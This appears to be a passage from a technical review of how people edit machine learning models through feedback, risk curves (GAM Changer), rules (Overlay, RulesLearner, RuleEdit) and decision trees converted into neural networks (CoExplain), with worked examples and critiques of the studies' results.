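If she repeats the 70%, A is 0.5, so she has added nothing and the estimate stays at 70%. If she answers 90%, A is about 0.79, and the estimate becomes 90%. Without the correction, it would be 95%.

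They tried this with reviews of kitchen products, using 500 reviews for training and 4,649 for testing. University students and researchers moved sliders to show how relevant they thought each of 70 words was to the star rating. The sliders started at zero for 23 people and at the model's own estimates for another 22.

| | Average squared error on the test reviews |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.835 |
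| Feedback, sliders start at zero | 1.749 |
| Feedback, sliders start at the model's estimates | 1.744 |
| The same feedback, corrected by the user model | 1.705 |

The correction reduced the error for all 22 people. The two uncorrected groups did about equally well, so seeing the estimates did no visible harm. But the software could make better use of the same answers by discounting the estimates it had shown.

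However, the user model may discount too much. Among people who had not seen the model's estimates, answers still had a correlation of 0.33 with those estimates, presumably because "disappointed" matters in the data and people recognise that it does. Among those who saw the estimates, the correlation was 0.46. Removing only the influence of the display should have brought it back to about 0.33, but the correction lowered it to −0.017. The correction also helped the ten people who said they had not considered the estimates much, although in theory their answers needed little correction. Some of the improvement may therefore have another cause, such as a general reduction in overconfidence.

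Daee and colleagues acknowledge that people don't combine evidence so rationally, and that a slider's starting position can pull answers towards it. Their experiment also had only one round of feedback.

### Errors by group

Looking at errors by group is the best remedy for the loan rule. If the officer draws ten applicants from district P instead of 20 from the whole bank, she has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one error and will probably see about three. A table of accuracy by district would show 70% for district P and 100% everywhere else.

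The breakdown also helps her judge a change before she accepts it. Wang and colleagues warn that people who watch only overall accuracy may make edits that harm underrepresented groups, so their software for editing risk curves reports performance for all records, for those in the part of the curve being edited, and for a chosen group such as women. *Orbit* (2024), a framework for designing systems that rank items, shows individual examples alongside overall results. Its designers say this avoids the local decisions that Wu and colleagues describe.

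If the officer compares dozens of districts with only a few applicants each, the rule will look wrong for some of them by chance, and she will overfit again if she rewrites it for each one. Before changing the rule for a district, she should check whether the problem also appears among new applicants from that district.

A breakdown by group would not have exposed the asthma rule. Patients with asthma died less often in the test data, so the model's predictions for them would have looked accurate. The researchers found the problem because they could read the rule and ask doctors about it.

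## How does a person edit a model whose logic can be read?

Some models are simple enough for a person to read and correct by hand. One kind is the generalized additive model, such as the later pneumonia model, which has a risk curve for each feature. Another is the rule-based model, which consists of if-then statements that a person can add, rewrite or delete.

### One curve for each feature

A generalized additive model, or GAM, has this form:

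g(y) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fk(xk)

Each x is the value of one feature, and each f is a curve that turns this value into a score. β0 is a constant that is the same for every instance. For a yes-or-no question, y is the predicted probability of "yes" and g(y) is its log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). The model adds the scores to β0 and converts the total into a probability. Logistic regression on numerical features is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

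Suppose the bank has a GAM with a constant of 0.3, and the loan officer changes the score for living in district P from −4 to 0:

| Applicant from district P | Income score | Total before | Chance of approval before | Total after | Chance of approval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 64,000 | 0.5 | −3.2 | 4% | 0.8 | 69% |
| Earns 30,000 | −1.5 | −5.2 | 0.5% | −1.2 | 23% |

The edit adds 4 to both totals, whatever the applicant earns. It doesn't change the income curve or affect people in other districts. The two probabilities rise by different amounts because the same increase in log-odds changes a probability more near 50% than near zero.

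Most current GAM software divides a continuous feature such as income into narrow ranges, called bins, and gives each bin its own score. The officer can raise the score for incomes between 60,000 and 70,000 without affecting anyone who earns more or less. She could not do this in a logistic regression with a single weight for income.

Some GAMs also include scores for pairs of features. If the bank's model has a score for district and income together, setting the district curve to zero leaves that score in place, so the model may still treat residents of district P differently.

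### A physician edits a sepsis model

Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, which displays one curve at a time and lets a person reshape it with a mouse. A physician on their team used it to edit a model that predicted whether a child had received treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model used seven measurements, such as temperature, and 83 keywords from the description of the child's complaint. The data covered 26,564 children at a large hospital, and the model's AUC was 0.865 on the 20% held out for testing.

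The physician loaded 5,000 training records and discussed the edits with three researchers on a video call. The temperature curve was roughly U-shaped, which made sense because both fever and an abnormally low temperature can be signs of sepsis. Three details looked wrong:

| Temperature | Shape of the curve | Physician's view | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 96°F | A peak in risk | No physiological reason for more risk at 96°F than at 95°F | Draw a straight line from 95 to 96.5°F |
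| 103 to 104°F | A small dip | Doctors may have delayed treatment to see whether fever medicine worked | Flatten the curve |
| 104 to 105.5°F | Several small dips | Inconsistent with physiology | Make the curve rise or stay level throughout |

For the last edit, GAM Changer uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve to the original that never falls. It chooses new scores that minimise

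sum over bins of (number of records in the bin) × (new score − old score)²

on the condition that no score is lower than the one before it. Suppose three neighbouring bins have scores of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.0 and contain 30, 10 and 30 children. The last two are in the wrong order, so both get their weighted average, (10 × 1.2 + 30 × 1.0) / 40 = 1.05. The smaller bin moves further because there is less evidence behind its score.

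The physician also preferred isotonic regression for the breathing-rate curve, which fluctuated at rates above normal. A straight line would have removed a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths a minute above normal. Children in this range often have bronchiolitis or asthma, which are unlikely to require sepsis treatment, so the plateau was probably informative.

Wang and colleagues do not report the sepsis model's AUC after these edits. They do report how one edit affected the accuracy of a GAM that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had a test AUC of 0.853. The model's predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger. The team raised the predicted risk for these patients to match that of slightly younger ones, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004.

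The overall drop in accuracy is small, at two extra errors among 5,000 records, but the edit affected only 28 of those patients, and accuracy among them fell by about seven percentage points. Both errors were false alarms. The 5,000 records also came from the training data, so the figure is a poor guide to accuracy on new patients.

*GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the software, reports that a random forest and another large collection of trees had also learned the drop in risk after 100. Only the GAM had a curve on which a doctor could easily spot the problem.

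The team planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for use in a large hospital and to monitor it over time. The paper contains no results from patients whose care depended on an edited model.

### Edits that contradict the records

In the pneumonia data, patients over 100 died less often than expected from the trend at younger ages. The team suggested that the small number of such patients might have distorted the pattern, or that people who live that long may be unusually good at recovering. If the second explanation is right, the edit makes the predictions worse. The doctors accepted this possibility because they were more worried about denying care to very old patients.

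The physician made a similar choice about blood pressure in the sepsis model. The predicted risk fell when a child's pressure was more than 15 points below normal for their age. Only 19 of the 5,000 children had readings more than 20 points below normal, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician gave all the bins below −15 the same high score as the bin just above −15, although this could cause more false alarms. The predicted risk also jumped for very high readings, which were probably errors too, but the physician left that jump unchanged.

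Removing the implausible fall and keeping the implausible rise makes sense if missing a case of sepsis is much worse than raising a false alarm, but the edited curve then combines an estimate of risk with a preference about errors. A hospital could instead leave the curve as its best estimate and lower the risk threshold at which doctors step in. Editing the curve can target particular readings, but a colleague who doesn't know about the edit may also lower the threshold and so account for the same preference twice.

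The right edit also depends on the disease. Wang and colleagues point out that false alarms do more harm than missed cases in prostate cancer screening, so they might lower the predicted risks in a model used for that screening.

Another reason to overrule the sepsis records is that they show who received treatment, which may differ from who needed it. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia model has the same problem. The team set the effect of asthma on predicted risk to zero. They acknowledge that asthma arguably should raise the risk, though the records don't show by how much.

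### Safeguards and correlated features

GAM Changer updates its breakdown of performance by group after every edit. It saves each edit as a new version with the time and a note, which the person can expand to explain her reasons. She can undo an edit or return to an earlier version, and she must confirm every edit before saving the final model.

The software also shows who an edit affects. For every other feature, it compares the affected records with the whole training set:

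distance = √( sum over values of (share among affected records − share among all records)² )

If 50% of all patients are women but 80% of the affected patients are, the distance for gender is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. The software lists the features with the largest distances first. For the edit to patients over 100, gender ranked second among the categorical features. Women live longer on average, so changing the age curve mainly changed predictions for women.

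Correlated features also cause difficulty, because training can split one effect between several curves. Suppose almost everyone in district P applies at the same branch of the bank. A model that scores the district −4 and the branch 0 makes the same predictions for these people as one that scores each −2. If training produces the second model and the officer deletes the district's effect, the branch still lowers their totals by 2. The applicant who earns 64,000 then has a 23% chance of approval instead of 69%.

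The officer can change one curve without changing the others, but another curve may have the same effect. GAM Changer would probably list the branch near the top when she selected district P, so she would know to check it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards can't prevent someone from overfitting the model, introducing bias or deliberately manipulating its predictions. The edit history helps with bias and manipulation only if someone else reviews it.

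### A rule placed over an existing model

A person can also edit rules that describe a model she can't read. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that generates rules that imitate a trained model and lets the person change them. The system, Overlay, applies her changes without retraining the model.

In their example, a rule approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree. The lender then lowers the age limit to 26. Take an applicant who is 28, earns 60,000 and has a master's degree:

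1. The model refuses the application.
2. The software finds that the applicant meets the new rule but not the old one.
3. It makes a copy of the application and changes the age to 31, one year above the old limit.
4. The same model judges the copy.
5. If the model approves the copy, the software approves the applicant and reports the rule that the person changed.

If the model rejects the copy too, age was probably not the only obstacle. The applicant may have missed earlier payments, for instance. The lender can treat the new rule as a soft constraint and let the rejection stand, or as a hard constraint that overrides the model. A hard constraint suits a legal requirement, while a soft one uses what the model has learned about everything the rule leaves out.

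The third step works only if the old rule describes the model accurately. If the model actually approves such applicants only from age 33, it will reject the 31-year-old copy, and the lender's new policy will have no effect under a soft constraint.

Daly and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets with a simulated user. The simulated corrections came from rules learned from all the data, including the test records, so they were better informed than a real person's could be. Soft constraints usually gave higher accuracy than hard ones, except on a dataset of tic-tac-toe games, where exact rules determine the answer.

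The ranking also changed when the underlying model had been trained on only 2% of the data. With hard constraints, accuracy quickly overtook that of an active-learning system retrained after every ten labels, but with soft constraints, accuracy soon fell behind that system's. A model trained on so little data makes few predictions worth preserving. Daly and colleagues suggest treating a growing gap between the two settings as a sign that the model needs retraining.

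AIMEE, another tool for updating models when policies change, also lets people edit rules. Like FROTE, it uses the edited rules to change the training data and then trains a new model (*AIMEE*, 2022). An edited rule is therefore data-level feedback in AIMEE but model-level feedback in Overlay.

### When two rules disagree

Two rules conflict if they give different labels to at least one instance that meets the conditions of both. Suppose one officer lowers the age limit to 26 and another adds a rule that refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than a year. A 28-year-old with a good income, a master's degree and a job she started six months ago meets the conditions of both rules. Daly and colleagues assume that no such conflicts exist and leave detecting them to other methods.

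EasyMiner, the rule editor that *Editable Machine Learning Models?* describes, applies the first rule in its list that matches a record, or a default rule if none matches. It ranks rules by confidence, which is how often a rule's answer is right for the records that meet its conditions. It breaks ties by the number of records that support each rule, then by putting shorter rules first. Moving a rule up the list can therefore change decisions even if its wording stays the same, and a sensible new rule may have no effect if a broader one is above it.

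RulesLearner, a tool for classifying text, avoids conflicts by using only rules that include sentences in a category, and none that exclude them. A sentence belongs to the category if any rule matches it. Adding a rule cannot lower recall, but it may lower precision. A person who wants to make an exception has to add a condition to every rule that wrongly matches.

In a GAM, edits to different curves add up. If one doctor raises the predicted risk for high temperatures and another raises it for fast breathing, a child with both gets both increases, which may be more than either doctor intended. GAM Changer had no way to merge edits that people made separately, though Wang and colleagues planned to add one.

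### What happened when people edited rules

RulesLearner learns rules from labelled sentences, then lets an expert select and change them. The expert can drop a condition from a rule and immediately see the effect on precision and recall, along with examples of the extra sentences the rule now matches. Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics*, tested it with six engineers who wrote such rules for a living.

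The task was to find sentences about communication between the parties to a contract. Four engineers started from the machine-learned rules, while the other two wrote their own rules with otherwise similar software. The training data came from 149 of IBM's purchasing contracts and the test data from 11 contracts from outside IBM, which made it harder to do well by memorising IBM's wording.

| | F1 score on the test contracts |
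|---|---|
| Four engineers with machine-learned rules | 0.55, 0.39, about 0.35 and 0.11 |
| One engineer with similar experience, without them | 0.22 |
| One engineer with over ten years' experience, without them | 0.56 |
| LSTM, a type of neural network, with no human editing | 0.36 to 0.44, depending on its size |

The figure of 0.35 follows from the average the paper reports. Three of the four engineers with machine-learned rules did better than the one comparable engineer without them, which is encouraging but could easily reflect differences between individuals. The lowest scorer's rules overfitted even though they were readable. She had reached an F1 of 0.78 on the training data, and Yang and colleagues suggest that she relied on this score because she didn't know the category well.

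The paper also claims that the engineers beat the neural network by 35.58% to 43.72%. This is almost certainly a mistake, because those numbers are the network's own F1 scores written as percentages. The four engineers averaged 0.35, slightly below the network's range. A current language model would also be much harder to beat than an LSTM.

Yang and colleagues then combined the rules of three engineers at a time. Three of the four combinations scored 0.55, and the other scored 0.42. The best engineer scored 0.55 alone and belongs to three of the four combinations, so pooling probably added little to her work. It may have helped the others, since 0.42 is higher than any of them scored alone.

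Other studies focus on whether people can understand and use the tools. *AIMEE* (2023) reports two studies with a total of 23 AI developers. The developers interpreted the rules correctly and saw possible benefits for working with colleagues, but they described ways rules did not help. Good edits require comprehension and usability, but these findings don't show that the edited models made better decisions.

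Non-experts found editing harder. When EasyMiner's developers gave rule lists to online participants, the participants tended to delete rules, which was the easiest edit to make. The developers then required several edits of each kind, but judging by the logs, participants seemed to struggle to connect changes in accuracy with their edits. The developers proposed showing the effect of each edit before the person confirms it.

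In *RuleEdit* (Lee and Teo, 2026), people edit rules with the help of previews. The study asked 21 health professionals and students to assess the movements of stroke patients on video. A neural network gave its own assessment, and simple rules compared measurements of the movement with thresholds. In the first part of the study, the software warned participants when the rules disagreed with the network. Participants' final assessments were right 82.0% of the time with the warnings and 69.7% without. Nobody had edited the rules yet, so the improvement came from reading them as a check on the network.

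Participants then corrected labels, chose rules and adjusted the rules' thresholds. One preview of an edit showed only the expected change in performance. A fuller preview also showed how the edit would rearrange patients on a map that placed similar patients close together.

| Change in performance from the original model | Simple preview | Fuller preview |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback applied to the patient it concerned | +11.50% | +36.38% |
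| Feedback pooled across patients | +2.38% | −5.05% |

The fuller preview helped participants tailor the system to one patient but led to worse results across patients. These edits were local corrections, even though many changed explicit rules. Lee and Teo recommend safeguards before anyone applies such edits more widely. They measured the changes on stored data, so it is unclear how the edited system would perform in a clinic.

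### Who decides what the model should say?

Wang and colleagues also watched seven data scientists use GAM Changer on a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media, and all had built GAMs at work. In sessions of about an hour, they tried the editing tools on suggested tasks and talked through their decisions. On a seven-point scale, they rated the software 6.14 on average for ease of use, and all seven gave it the top score for enjoyment. The study did not measure whether their edits improved the model's predictions.

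The participants could all read the same curve, but they still disagreed about one of the suggested edits. The model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little debt. Five participants thought this was reasonable, because people without debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five still raised the score for people with almost no debt, one because they wanted a consistent relationship between debt and risk, and the other because they didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first.

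One participant thought that retraining a model until it learned the expected pattern was more objective than editing it directly. But someone who keeps retraining until she likes the result is also imposing her judgement, and it is harder for others to see what she changed. Another participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want", but also thought that the edit history could help auditors.

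Several participants already changed their models by other means. At one participant's company, a legal compliance team inspected the model and decided which features it could use. Two participants had to remove strange patterns because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants, and an explanation based on such a pattern might make no sense. Another participant smoothed curves automatically and said that some of these changes had improved accuracy in deployment, but this is one person's report and has no figures.

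People affected by a model's decisions may also have a claim to intervene. *Editable Machine Learning Models?* connects rule editing with the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. An applicant could use this right to ask for a person to review the bank's refusal, but it doesn't entitle her to rewrite its rule. If the officer responds by editing the model instead of changing that one decision, the edit also changes the outcome for other applicants, who had no say.

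## Can a person rewrite a neural network by editing its explanation?

A person who edits a risk curve or a list of rules is editing the model itself. A neural network is hard to edit this way because its decisions come from many numerical weights that mean little on their own. CoExplain, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2026, fits a decision tree that describes the network. The person edits this tree or writes a new one, and CoExplain converts it into a neural network that it can train further.

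### Reading: a tree that imitates the network

CoExplain describes a network by training a decision tree on the network's own answers instead of the correct labels. If the bank's network refuses an applicant, the tree learns "refuse" for that applicant, even if the bank should have approved the loan. The tree is called a surrogate explanation, and the process is called distillation. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) mentions TREPAN, which already extracted trees from neural networks in 1995.

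CoExplain tries trees of several depths and keeps the most faithful one, meaning the one that agrees with the network most often. In the user study, average faithfulness was 97.5% when predicting income, 96.8% for house prices and 96.5% for heart disease.

Chen and colleagues report only average faithfulness, which doesn't show where the explanation and the network disagree. Suppose a tree matches the bank's network for 970 of 1,000 applicants, but all 30 mismatches are among the 40 people who reach one leaf, or end point, of the tree. The tree is then wrong about the network for three quarters of the people in that leaf. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about explanations, describes faithfulness separately for each leaf, which would reveal the problem.

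The figures also come from a limited set of cases. The survey distinguishes this kind of agreement from equivalence, where the surrogate matches the model for every possible input. Some algorithms can build one tree equivalent to a collection of trees, but CoExplain's distillation does not guarantee equivalence.

*How do I fool you?* (2019) proves that a misleading explanation can match a model completely while leaving out a prohibited feature, if other features allow someone to reconstruct it. For example, if bank branch and district P always coincide, a tree that tests the branch could imitate a network that uses the district, and a loan officer who wanted to delete the district from the tree would not find it. A faithful surrogate can also be less accurate than the network it imitates. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a simple surrogate closely matched a network's predictions of medical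 insurance costs but predicted the actual costs less accurately.

### Writing: a tree becomes a network

CoExplain can turn a person's tree into a network without any training. Take a tree with two tests. If x₁ is at least τ₁, the answer is class I. Otherwise, the answer is class I if x₂ is at least τ₂, and class II if it isn't. The network has three layers:

1. Each test gets a pair of neurons. One outputs 1 if the instance passes the test and 0 if it fails, and the other does the reverse.
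2. A path through the tree may require several results at once, such as failing both tests. For this "and", a neuron computes max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only if p and q are both 1.
3. Several paths may lead to the same class. For this "or", the network adds the scores of the paths and caps the total at 1.

For the two-test tree, this gives:

score for I = min(1, pass₁ + max(0, fail₁ + pass₂ − 1))

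score for II = max(0, fail₁ + fail₂ − 1)

As long as the first layer outputs only 0 or 1, the network always gives the same answer as the tree. But to train a network by gradient descent, the software has to work out whether a slightly higher or lower threshold would help. A neuron that jumps straight from 0 to 1 gives no such information. CoExplain therefore replaces the jump with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

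pass₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x₁ − τ₁)))

Here s is the slope, which sets how sharply the output changes near the threshold. The formula in the paper has no s, which amounts to a slope of 1. Suppose both inputs are 0.5 below their thresholds, so that the tree gives class II:

| Slope | Score for I | Score for II | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.24 | I |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.46 | II |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | II |

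With a slope of 1, the network gives a different answer from the tree it came from. When both inputs are the same distance below their thresholds, the network and the tree agree only if the slope multiplied by that distance is more than about 0.69.

A distance of 0.5 is not unusual. An income rule in the paper's appendix tests whether marital status and investment gains, both yes-or-no attributes, are above 0.5. If the software codes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, everybody is 0.5 from both thresholds. With a slope of 1, the rule "high income if married or with investment gains, otherwise low" would become a network that predicts a high income for everyone.

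A steeper sigmoid solves this problem but makes training harder. Biau, Scornet and Welbl (2016), in *Neural Random Forests*, convert trees into networks with a similar curve and show that the curve approaches the exact jump as the slope grows. Lutz, Arnould and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Tree-based Initialization for Neural Networks*, warn that a very steep curve is flat almost everywhere, so the training signal vanishes. For an input 0.5 from its threshold, the signal for moving the threshold is about 260 times weaker with a slope of 20 than with a slope of 1. Lutz and colleagues tune the steepness for each dataset.

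Chen and colleagues write that CoExplain can convert a tree into a network exactly. This is true for neurons with a step activation, but sigmoid neurons only approximate the tree, and only if they are steep enough. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a slope. The software may well use a steep one or rescale the inputs, since several participants said that the model's predictions followed their rules. The high faithfulness scores don't show whether the network matches the tree the person wrote, because they compare the network with a tree fitted to it afterwards, which may be different.

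The slope is explicit in an earlier system from Silva and Gombolay (2019), *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, which turns a person's decision tree into a network that controls a simulated agent. The agent then improves by trial and error. With a low slope, it follows the person's rules less strictly and explores more. In their user study, networks built from untrained people's trees earned over 80% more expected reward than the baselines before any training, and over 60% more afterwards.

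An even earlier system, KBANN (1994), also started from an expert's rules. As Opitz and Shavlik describe in *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, it converted the rules into a network and refined them by training. It was good at removing unnecessary conditions but couldn't learn a rule that the expert had left out, because it never added neurons. CoExplain includes spare neurons to learn missing rules, with all their weights set to zero. If that description is literally correct, some of them would be useless, because a neuron in the middle layers gets no training signal when all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero. KBANN gave its spare connections small weights instead.

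Writing a tree in CoExplain replaces the old network. If the old network handled some cases in a way its tree didn't show, the new one doesn't inherit that behaviour. Overlay, by contrast, continues to use the original model.

### Enhancing: training with the person's rule as a guide

CoExplain's training features were based on a preliminary study in which 14 people from a university wrote and edited rules by hand. Most preferred rules that made sense to them, even when the researchers had supplied a more accurate one. But they had trouble choosing thresholds, such as a cut-off for blood pressure, and some wanted help improving weak parts of a rule while keeping the rest.

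CoExplain lets a person ask for two kinds of change. A threshold enhancement might change "at least 5" to "at least 5.5". The software freezes every part of the network except the numbers in the first layer that hold the thresholds, and the person can lock any threshold she wants to keep. A topology enhancement lets all the weights change, so it can add, remove or rearrange tests. CoExplain shows the resulting tree next to the person's own, and she can accept all or part of it.

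During training, the software tries to minimise a loss with three parts:

L = L_data(ŷ, y) + λ_b × L_behaviour(ỹ, ỹ′) + λ_t × L_topology(d̂, d)

- **Data:** the network's answers ŷ should match the correct labels y.
- **Behaviour:** the answers ỹ of the new tree should match the answers ỹ′ of the person's tree.
- **Topology:** the new tree should have a similar structure to the person's tree. Here d is the distance between the two trees, and d̂ is an estimate of it.

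The person sets λ_b and λ_t with two sliders. Raising them keeps the new tree closer to hers, usually at some cost in accuracy.

The distance d is the tree edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and updates that turn one tree into the other. For example, suppose the officer's tree first checks that income is at least 50,000, then that the applicant lives outside district P. It approves only people who pass both tests. If each operation counts as one, the distances for three possible changes are:

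| Change to the tree | Edit distance | Whose outcome changes |
|---|---|---|
| Test the district first, then income | 2 | Nobody's |
| Delete the district test | 2 | Everyone in district P who earns at least 50,000 |
| Raise the income threshold to 500,000 | 1 | Almost everyone the bank used to approve |

The edit distance helps keep a tree recognisable to the person who wrote it, but it is a poor measure of how much the tree's decisions have changed. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, point out that many different trees can have the same decision boundary, although they may behave differently when a value is missing. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) shows how to check quickly whether two trees always agree. The algorithm pairs each path in one tree with every path in the other that ends in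 a different answer, and checks whether any instance could follow both. If no pair has such an instance, the trees are equivalent.

CoExplain can't train the network on the edit distance directly, because a separate algorithm builds the tree and gradients don't pass through it. A second model estimates the distance from the network's weights instead. As printed, the topology loss is the squared difference between the estimated distance and the real one. If the new tree is nine edits away and the estimate is nine, the loss is zero, so it rewards accurate estimates rather than similar trees. Presumably the software also trains the network to reduce the estimated distance.

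The behaviour part is unclear for a related reason. The formula compares the answers of two trees, neither of which passes gradients to the network. But a caption elsewhere in the paper describes comparing the network's own answers with those of the person's tree, which would work.

### Three groups and three tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the system with 43 people aged 19 to 30, who predicted whether a person had a high income, whether a house had a high price and whether a patient had a high risk of heart disease. Fifteen participants had a read-only tree. Fourteen (the editable group) could write and edit a tree by hand and see an accuracy score on the screen. The other 14 (the CoExplain group) could also ask for enhancements.

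To create a disagreement between the participants and the network, the researchers split the income and heart disease data by gender and the house data by the age of the building. They trained the original network on one part of each dataset. From the other part, they derived a guideline, a short decision tree that they gave to participants as background knowledge.

| Average | Read-only | Editable | CoExplain |
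|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data like the original network's | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on data like the guideline's | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edit distance to the guideline | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Edits made by the person | – | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Rounds of editing | – | 3.62 | 1.59 |
| Editing time in minutes | – | 7.18 | 3.36 |

People who could edit produced models that were closer to the guideline but less accurate on data like the original network's. Enhancements recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The paper calls CoExplain's accuracy "near-optimal", which seems generous when it was nine points below the read-only model's.

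The main effect of group on accuracy on the guideline's data was not statistically significant, although the differences look large. The effect varied significantly between tasks, so the averages may combine a large improvement on one task with little on another. The differences in edit distance were significant. The CoExplain group's trees were about twice as far from the guideline as the editable group's but scored slightly higher on the guideline's data, which again suggests that edit distance is a weak predictor of behaviour.

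One participant's session on the income task shows how people used the enhancements. The participant's first tree classified about 66.0% of the training data correctly. CoExplain made four edits, which raised this training accuracy to 71.8%. The participant accepted them and made further changes, which lowered it to 68.6%, and the next enhancement raised it to 71.9%. After another round, the participant accepted a final version with a training accuracy of 73.8%.

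Participants also had to predict the model's answers for 20 cases in each task, first with the tree hidden and then with it visible:

| Correct predictions of the model's answer | Read-only | Editable | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, tree hidden | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Income, tree visible | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House price, tree hidden | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| House price, tree visible | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
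| Heart disease, tree hidden | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Heart disease, tree visible | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

Both editing groups did significantly better than the read-only group. The read-only group did surprisingly poorly, since a tree that matches the network in about 97% of cases should let a careful reader predict nearly all its answers. For house prices, seeing the tree made almost no difference. Some participants may have relied on their own knowledge instead of the tree. One complained that it seemed illogical for more bedrooms to lead to a lower price.

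Trees may also be harder to use than they look. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built a computer model of how people use explanations. The model reproduced the finding that people have more trouble remembering and applying tree rules than linear weights, where each feature adds to or subtracts from a total.

### Was the model aligned with the person?

Chen and colleagues conclude that editing improved both alignment and understanding. They measured alignment by the edit distance between the final model and a guideline they had supplied, so a participant who copied the guideline would have had a perfect score of zero. Someone who knew better and wrote a different rule would have looked less aligned, even if the model did exactly what she wanted. The preliminary study suggests that this is a problem, since most of its participants preferred their own logic.

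The appendix makes the result harder to interpret because it describes the guideline's data as representing partial, textbook-like knowledge and the original network's data as representing the real world. By that description, the editable group replaced a model that was right about the real world 78.9% of the time with one that was right 59.8% of the time. People may reasonably accept such a loss of accuracy if the data are misleading, as with the asthma patients, but neither dataset in this study had a known fault for participants to correct.

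The read-only group was also a weak comparison for alignment. Its members couldn't change the model, which had learned from different data, so the model's distance from the guideline was bound to stay large. Still, the study shows that people can use the editor to bring a model closer to a given rule.

A similar problem affects the results on understanding. The editing groups were predicting a model built from rules they had written, and one participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." The read-only group had to learn a stranger's rule that conflicted with the guideline. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the generation effect, the tendency of people to remember things better when they produce them themselves. But the participants' rules may also have been simpler or closer to what they already believed. A better test would also give each finished tree to someone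 who hadn't written it. If the writers still predicted the model better, the generation effect would be a more convincing explanation.

The comparison between the editable and CoExplain groups avoids these problems, because both groups could change the model. Its weakness is that the 14 people in the editable group are very probably the same 14 who took part in the preliminary study, although the paper never says so directly. Both groups have the participant codes E1 to E14, did the same three tasks and received the same payment. The paper also states that it analyses the preliminary participants' predictions along with the main study.

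If so, the account of the main study needs correcting. The paper reports random assignment to the three groups, which would hardly have been possible for people whose comments shaped the design of CoExplain. The preliminary participants also had to think aloud while they edited and describe any difficulties, whereas the description of the main study mentions interviews but no thinking aloud. Thinking aloud takes time, so it may account for some of the difference between 7.18 and 3.36 minutes.

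The CoExplain group may also have spent less time editing because they deferred to the software. They accepted 89.7% of its suggested edits. Some acceptances seem well judged, such as when a pharmacy student took a suggested heart-rate threshold because she didn't know the normal range. Another participant wanted the house price rule to include age, but the software kept removing it and the participant decided to follow the software. The paper presents this as a step towards understanding the model, but the participant could equally have given up. Others did object, for instance when an enhancement dropped the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

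Chen and colleagues also tested only the setting in which people write a rule first and the software then adapts it. No participant started from a trained network, read its tree, found a fault and corrected it, though this is part of the process that makes CoExplain distinctive. No participant labelled data either, so the paper's comparison with labelling is a simulation.

### Larger models, other data and mistaken users

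The models in the study were small. They had four or five features, and no tree had more than four levels of tests or 16 leaves. The corresponding networks had about 150 neurons. Chen and colleagues say the method can handle larger models, and give the example of a ten-level tree that becomes a network of 20,460 neurons. Such a tree could have 1,023 tests, too many for a person to check. They suggest dividing a large model into modules that people edit separately, but they haven't tested this.

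At the size the study did test, it isn't obvious that a neural network is necessary. A four-level tree matched the network's answers about 97% of the time, so the bank could use the tree and let the officer edit it. With the network, gradient descent can refine her rule while keeping it similar to what she wrote. But the survey describes algorithms that search directly for the best small tree, with limits on its structure, and the study didn't compare CoExplain with any of them.

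A stronger reason for using a network is that it can handle images or sound, where a tree of simple tests would be no use. CoExplain can't edit such a network directly, so Chen and colleagues propose first extracting meaningful concepts from the data and applying rules to those. They tried this with electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Standard software measured features such as the length of each phase of the heartbeat. The researchers turned each of nine decision trees from a medical textbook into a small network and trained the networks to recognise 21 diagnoses.

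The system reached an accuracy of 92.0% and an AUC of 0.836. The accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison. If a typical recording has one of the 21 diagnoses and the figure is an average over all of them, a model that never diagnosed anything would score about 95%. The demonstration also used the textbook's trees instead of human edits, so it doesn't show whether doctors could correct the system. And if the extracted concepts are misleading, editing the rules that use them won't help. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the concepts editable too.

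In another demonstration, a large language model was asked to improve an income rule. One test in its answer refers to "hours-per-week", although the original rule calls that attribute "working-hours". Somebody has to catch this small error before the software turns the rule into a network.

Most participants in the study were not experts, and Chen and colleagues accept that people may write mistaken or biased rules. They argue that because the person and the software edit the same tree, training on data can correct the person's errors, and the person can see the corrections. But they acknowledge that this can't fully prevent people from trusting their own rules too much or accepting the software's suggestions too readily.

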